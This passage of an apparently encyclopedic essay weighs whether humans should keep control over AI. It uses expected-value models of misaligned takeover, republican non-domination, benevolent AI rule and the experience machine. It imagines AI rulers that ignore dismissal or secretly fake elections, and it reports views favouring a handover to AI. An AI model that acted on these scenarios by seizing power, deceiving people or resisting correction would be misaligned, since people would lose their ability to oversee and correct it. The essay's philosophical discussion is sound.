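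If humans stayed in control, they could still keep digital workers in misery, as they keep chickens now, and this would lower *u*. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if developers create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger humanity. Confining such a system, or changing its goals until it obeys, might protect people but wrong the system.

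In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how people should treat minds with alien values. He responds to Hanson's complaint that people worried about AI treat it as an outsider and want too much control over the future's values. Carlsmith finds parts of the complaint unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort. He urges people to be gentle towards AI without assuming it will be gentle in return. As a warning against that assumption, he cites Timothy Treadwell, who spent his summers among Alaskan grizzly bears until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith suggests extending to AI some of the tolerance and respect for boundaries that let people with different values live together.

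A duty to treat AI well doesn't imply a duty to let it run the universe. Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two, especially since companies will be able to design AI to attract sympathy. A PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than real humans, and anyone who objected to giving it power would look heartless.

### How much humans would achieve

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks human control may be a low standard, though most of the argument about *v* assumes it is a high one. He puts humanity's chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century above 80%. But he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future, which he defines as one better than 99.99% of the futures we might expect.

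A future might have to get many things right at once to have much value. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a model that multiplies separate factors, each between zero and one. If a civilisation scored 60% on each of five factors, such as how it treated digital minds and how it used space, its total would be 0.6^5, or about 8%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures with negative value, which seem easy to produce.

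A low score needn't mean that life is dismal. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even today's world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Its inhabitants could still be delighted with it.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt the human standard, which is that humans also differ from one another in their values. If small errors in an AI's values are as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, people should also fear a future that other humans optimise. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly say it is far from obvious that developers should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sadists.

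AI could even help a civilisation do better. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI could reach a near-best future if its AI systems discovered the right moral view and acted on it. Forethought, the research group that published their essays, has asked whether the best future would leave most high-stakes moral decisions to AI. MacAskill nevertheless counts misaligned takeover as worth roughly zero, and Barnett disputes this.

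This assumption affects how MacAskill ranks priorities. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, guaranteeing survival adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Guaranteeing that a surviving civilisation reaches the best future adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If all the failures were AI takeovers with *v* = 0.05, preventing them would add only 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.01, and the ratio would be 72. MacAskill doesn't conclude that improving good futures is clearly the higher priority, because it may be much harder.

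### What two different estimates imply

Suppose humans would achieve a tenth of the possible value, so *u* = 0.1. The table compares an AI that would achieve half as much as humans with one that would achieve a thousandth as much. It uses Christiano's estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

| | *v* = 0.05 | *v* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value lost in a takeover** | 0.05 | 0.0999 |
| **Gain from cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point** | 0.0005 | 0.000999 |
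| **Gain from doubling *v*** | 0.011 | 0.000022 |
| **Highest extinction risk worth accepting to avoid a takeover** | 50% | 99.9% |

The first AI creates 500 times as much value as the second, yet preventing its takeover is half as important as preventing the second's. Even if misaligned AI created nothing of value, the loss from a takeover could be no more than the 0.1 that humans would have created. So a total utilitarian can have a good reason to keep humans in control without showing that AI's civilisation would be worthless. The reason becomes weak only if the value AI would create (*v*) comes close to the value humans would create (*u*), and it reverses if *v* is higher.

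The choice between the two estimates matters much more when deciding whether to improve the values of AI that might take over. Doubling *v* from 0.05 to 0.1 would make a takeover harmless by the totalist measure, which is as good as preventing it. Doubling it from 0.0001 would do about as much good as cutting the chance of takeover by a fiftieth of a percentage point. In both cases, humans who kept control would still miss nine-tenths of the possible value. Raising *u* from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.078 after allowing for the 22% chance of takeover, which is more than would be gained by eliminating that chance in either column.

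Uncertainty about *v* is a reason to keep control for now, because people could hand it over later if they learned that AI would do better. Suppose keeping control gives 0.1, and there is a 10% chance that *v* is 0.5 and a 90% chance that it is 0.0001. Handing over immediately gives an average of about 0.05. Finding out first, and handing over only if *v* is 0.5, gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. Christiano makes this argument without the numbers, and MacAskill likewise hopes for a period he calls "viatopia", in which society keeps many futures open and makes its major decisions carefully. Reaching 0.14 depends on people investigating the question and being willing to act on an answer that favoured AI. If they would never give up control, the average is 0.1.

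## Whether losing self-government is a harm when lives go well

A total utilitarian has a reason to keep humans in control only if doing so might raise total welfare. Many other people would want humans to govern themselves even if it made nobody happier. To see whether they have a good reason, suppose a benevolent AI rules the Earth and will stay benevolent, and everyone is safe, rich and content. Any objection to this world has to be about the loss of control itself or the risk people took in giving it up.

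The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (a Bulgarian reprint), puts a similar choice to Americans. If they press a red button, China pulls so far ahead that they can hardly follow what is happening in science, the economy or world politics. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, mood-lifting drugs and perhaps long, luxurious lives without work, but they can never take back control. Klein thinks technologists who promise a utopia are offering the same bargain, with AI in China's place. Some readers might refuse the bargain out of national rivalry, which wouldn't apply to AI. But China's leaders are at least human, so anyone who refuses to be ruled by them needs a reason to accept being ruled by something more alien.

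### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit made the best-known argument that people under a benevolent ruler still lack something. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom is *non-domination*, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life as they please. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is not free, even though nobody interferes with him, because the master could start at any moment.

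Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI in his paper *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He thinks people shouldn't want to become the pets of superintelligent computers, however well the computers look after them. Bales defines domination as being under illegitimate power. He agrees that AI in control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in this sense, even if it never used its power against them. The one exception he allows is that AI systems that respected people might build institutions that stopped other systems from gaining illegitimate power over people.

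Pettit's argument depends on the difference between what a ruler won't do and what it can't do. If an AI's design made it impossible for it to mistreat people, it would be hard to call it a master. But a superintelligence could probably redesign itself, and people would have no way to stop it. Any realistic AI ruler would therefore be like the kind slave owner, who is able to mistreat people but doesn't.

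Critics reply that people are at one another's mercy everywhere. An army could overthrow almost any government, and a crowd could overpower almost any individual. Republicans, the philosophical term for people who share Pettit's view, answer that citizens can use courts, elections and divided powers to make such abuses difficult. Critics can then respond that the likelihood of abuse is what matters, and that a reliably benevolent AI might be less likely to abuse its power than a human government. This is a good answer if freedom is valuable because it keeps people safe. It won't persuade someone who thinks that adults should have the standing to refuse a ruler's decisions, and that a slave lacks it even if his master's kindness is perfectly predictable.

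In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Such a limit would address AI's power as well as its character. Pettit's argument supports this limit more directly than it supports making AI kind. Even with the limit, one company or government could dominate other people if it controlled the strongest permitted AI.

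### Dean Ball on the end of human primacy

Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, defends human primacy in *The Silent Consensus*. He adapted the essay from his Harvard lecture of 22 October 2026, and OpenAI published it with a note that the views are his own.

Ball's essay starts with a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods. If they do this better than people, even people assisted by AI, human involvement only slows the company down. Its managers and owners then have a strong incentive to stop making decisions. If the same happens across the world economy, humans give up their primacy over commerce, and markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball says anyone can only guess what would happen next. People might grow rich, a few humans might hold extraordinary power over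 the rest, or everyone might be powerless together. He calls the expectation that human primacy will end in one of these ways the "silent consensus". He also warns that people could reach an outcome they dislike through decisions that were each wise.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told his audience that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it is inevitable rather than good. As evidence against them, he said that someone who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago would probably have predicted much more unemployment from today's AI than has occurred. That is fair evidence that AI displaces people more slowly than its capabilities suggest, but in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse.

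Ball (2026) would clearly refuse Klein's bargain. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, he writes that no amount of discovery, technology or growth is worth sacrificing people's long-run individual autonomy. He also wants human institutions to keep primacy in world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that would seem alien today. These aims are separate, because under a tolerant AI ruler people might choose their homes, friends, religions and pastimes more freely than almost anyone can now, while humanity had no influence over civilisation. Ball links the aims mainly because he thinks rulers who don't need people have little reason to respect their autonomy. In the scenario considered here, the ruler does respect it, so the case for primacy needs another reason.

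The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* describes a lecture in which Ball argued that humanity's history of building society and civilisation justifies its continued control. He said AI systems may join the conversation but have to recognise that it is a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". The Salient's writer agrees that people should keep their primacy but complains that Ball never explains what makes human rule valuable, other than that the rulers are human.

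The appeal to history has some force. Even if newcomers could run a town better than its residents, most people would still think the residents had a right to decide how it is run. But people alive today inherited nearly all of civilisation rather than building it, and AI systems that learned from the same books might claim to be heirs too.

A writer in The Salient would rather defend human rule by appealing to virtue, and thinks AI should help people become freer and choose well. This suggests that contented people could be harmed without noticing, because governing takes practice and people who never have to make difficult public decisions could lose the ability to make them. How much they lost would depend on what else they did. Raising children and running a club also take judgement, though mistakes there rarely affect millions of strangers.

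Keeping humans in charge might also require limiting people's freedom. Ball said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, people might have to abandon "many foundational tenets of liberalism". The Harvard Salient, in a hostile summary of a lecture he gave, understood him to be considering restricted access to knowledge about AI and perhaps a nationalised industry. Someone who values individual autonomy above everything else might object less to a tolerant AI ruler than to the measures needed to prevent one.

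### Teslo's warning about the good futures

Teslo wrote *Handing over humanity* in November 2026 for people who want humanity to survive. She mentions others who don't, such as the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Teslo has little to say to them, but she warns everyone else that even the futures AI researchers call good may preserve much less of what people love about being human than they imagine.

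She objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. In her view, those who expect this future treat the permanent loss of human work almost as a given, yet have no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. She thinks that even personal relationships would be uncertain. Since AI's own makers warn that it could kill everyone, she would have expected them to describe more clearly the future that is supposed to justify the risk.

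Teslo's points about work and relationships differ from the point about democracy. If people were lonely and felt useless, their lives wouldn't be going well, and a benevolent AI would have a reason to help, perhaps by leaving some work for people or encouraging them to rely on one another. But it couldn't restore self-government without giving up its own power. Teslo's essay is therefore partly a prediction that lives under AI would be worse than its supporters expect, and partly a claim that good lives wouldn't be enough.

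She also objects to how people are reaching the decision. The employee of an AI company who described this future to her said that nobody could stop superintelligence and that he saw no other option for humanity. Teslo was struck by how casually he said it, as though somebody elsewhere had already settled the question. She blames the public too for dismissing such talk as marketing instead of joining the argument. She doesn't assume the employee is right, because building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

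### What the experience machine can show

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) separates views of what makes a life good. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person.

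| View of a good life | Plugging in for life | Benevolent AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant experience is all that matters** | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
| **Getting what you want matters** | A loss if you want real friends and achievements | A loss if you want humans to govern |
| **Some things are good whatever you feel or want** | A loss if real achievement is one of them | A loss if self-government is one of them |

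If Nozick is right, people under AI rule could feel content even though they had lost something. But unlike people in his experience machine, they could write real novels and have real friends, so they would keep most of what he thought the machine took away. Someone could therefore consistently refuse the machine and accept AI rule.

A closer test would be a machine that faked only politics. An AI would let people hold elections and debate laws but secretly make every important decision itself. Citizens would believe they were in charge and feel just as they would if it were true. Anyone who thinks these people are missing something, even if the AI decides wisely, thinks self-government has value beyond how it feels. That value could come from shaping a future together, just as a band might rather write its own songs than perform better ones by a stranger.

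Intuitions about such cases aren't very reliable, because people tend to prefer whatever they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives so far inside an experience machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives outside it, roughly half chose to stay connected. People who grew up under a benevolent AI might likewise find human government strange and frightening.

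### How much self-government people have now

Most people have very little influence to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Many people can't choose their rulers at all. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024.

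Human rulers have also done terrible things. Mao's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is quite different from a democracy's. Someone living under such a dictator might gain welfare and personal freedom from a benevolent AI without losing any say in government.

Writing on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he thinks people object to AI rulers because they see the state as the highest expression of a people's life, which means its leader must be one of them. He contrasts this with the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals. He says people should mourn the lives that better politicians could have saved. If politics keeps declining at the recent rate for another 50 years, he expects dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. In his view, rejecting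 a wise and decent ruler because it runs in a data centre would be a harmful prejudice.

This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only to the ruler's species. It is weaker against Pettit, who would object just as much to a benevolent human king. A voter has little influence because millions of others have as much as she does, but together they can remove the government. Under an AI they couldn't remove, people would not have that shared power. People in autocracies may lack it too, but they can still hope to win it, as South Koreans did in 1987.

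Someone who cares only about welfare can accept all this and still prefer the AI. In a democracy, free elections and a free press improve people's lives by exposing failures and punishing the politicians responsible. If a ruler made people's lives go better without them, someone who cares only about welfare would have no reason to want elections.

### Mistakes nobody can correct

People who chose an AI ruler couldn't be certain that it was benevolent, so even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want a way back. Suppose that people's lives have an average value of 100 under a good AI ruler, 60 under human government and 0 under a bad AI ruler, and let *p* be the probability that the ruler is good. If the handover is permanent, its expected value is 100*p*, so it beats human government only if *p* is above 60%. If people can quickly dismiss a bad ruler, the expected value is

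100*p* + 60(1 − *p*),

which is better than human government for any *p* above zero. At *p* = 0.9, the power to dismiss the ruler raises the expected value from 90 to 96.

That gain disappears if a bad ruler ignores the dismissal. If *q* is the probability that a bad ruler would obey, the power to dismiss it is worth 60(1 − *p*)*q*, which is only 0.6 at *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. A constitutional right to dismiss the AI is therefore worth little unless people, or other AI systems on their side, could enforce it.

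Good intentions don't prevent every mistake either. An AI that had faithfully acted on the moral opinions of most Europeans in 1700 would have protected the slave trade. People eventually changed those opinions by arguing, organising and rebelling. An AI ruler might be better at moral reasoning than any human reformer, but if it wasn't, the people who noticed its errors would need some way to correct it.

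### Consent, exit and control over what matters

In Bales's example, the basketball coach's power is legitimate partly because the players consent to it, but they can also leave the team. People who voted for permanent AI rule would bind children who had never agreed to it. And if they held the vote because everyone thought superintelligence was unstoppable, the result would be weak evidence that they wanted AI rule.

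A right to leave would help with both problems. The AI could set aside land, or later a planet, for people who preferred to govern themselves, and this would take up very little of what it controlled. The settlers would make their own laws, and those who didn't like the laws could move back. They would still depend on the AI not to invade, so Pettit would say it dominated them. A small country beside a much stronger neighbour is in a similar position, and most people would still rather live in a small democracy than have no democracy.

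In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to reliably achieve them. A farmer with complete control of his fields and a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

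On their account, being in control requires four things. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working cycle of finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They must be able to overcome obstacles, and their smaller goals mustn't conflict with their larger ones. Control comes in levels, so people can lose control over some things but not others.

A town under AI rule might meet all four requirements when it rebuilt its harbour, since its residents could choose the plan, watch the work and change their minds. Humanity might still have no comparable control over how civilisation used the stars. Even well-fed people wouldn't control their food supply if the AI would deliver food whatever they decided.

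This middle position is useful because it lets people ask which decisions they most want to keep, but it doesn't entirely escape Pettit's objection. The town controls its harbour only while the AI lets it, and if the AI began to interfere, the residents couldn't stop it. Whether they are reliably in control depends on whether "reliably" means that the AI won't interfere or that it couldn't succeed if it tried.

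Chin and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people can be slavery. If AI systems deserved moral consideration, human rule over them could be domination too. Pettit's principle would then favour arrangements that left neither side at the other's mercy, such as shared courts that both could rely on, over permanent human primacy.

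### What people say they want

By late 2026 several AI leaders had publicly rejected a handover to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't want to be a Labrador and that people should go on making decisions, inventing things and shaping their own future. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people shouldn't accept a handover of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If Ball is right about competition, these leaders' companies could still help bring about a handover that none of them wants.

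The public seems divided about giving AI political power. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. In China 75% liked the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. Neither question is close to Klein's, because voters could take a few parliamentary seats back from an algorithm, and people who want more say over AI in their own lives might still be willing to let it run the government.
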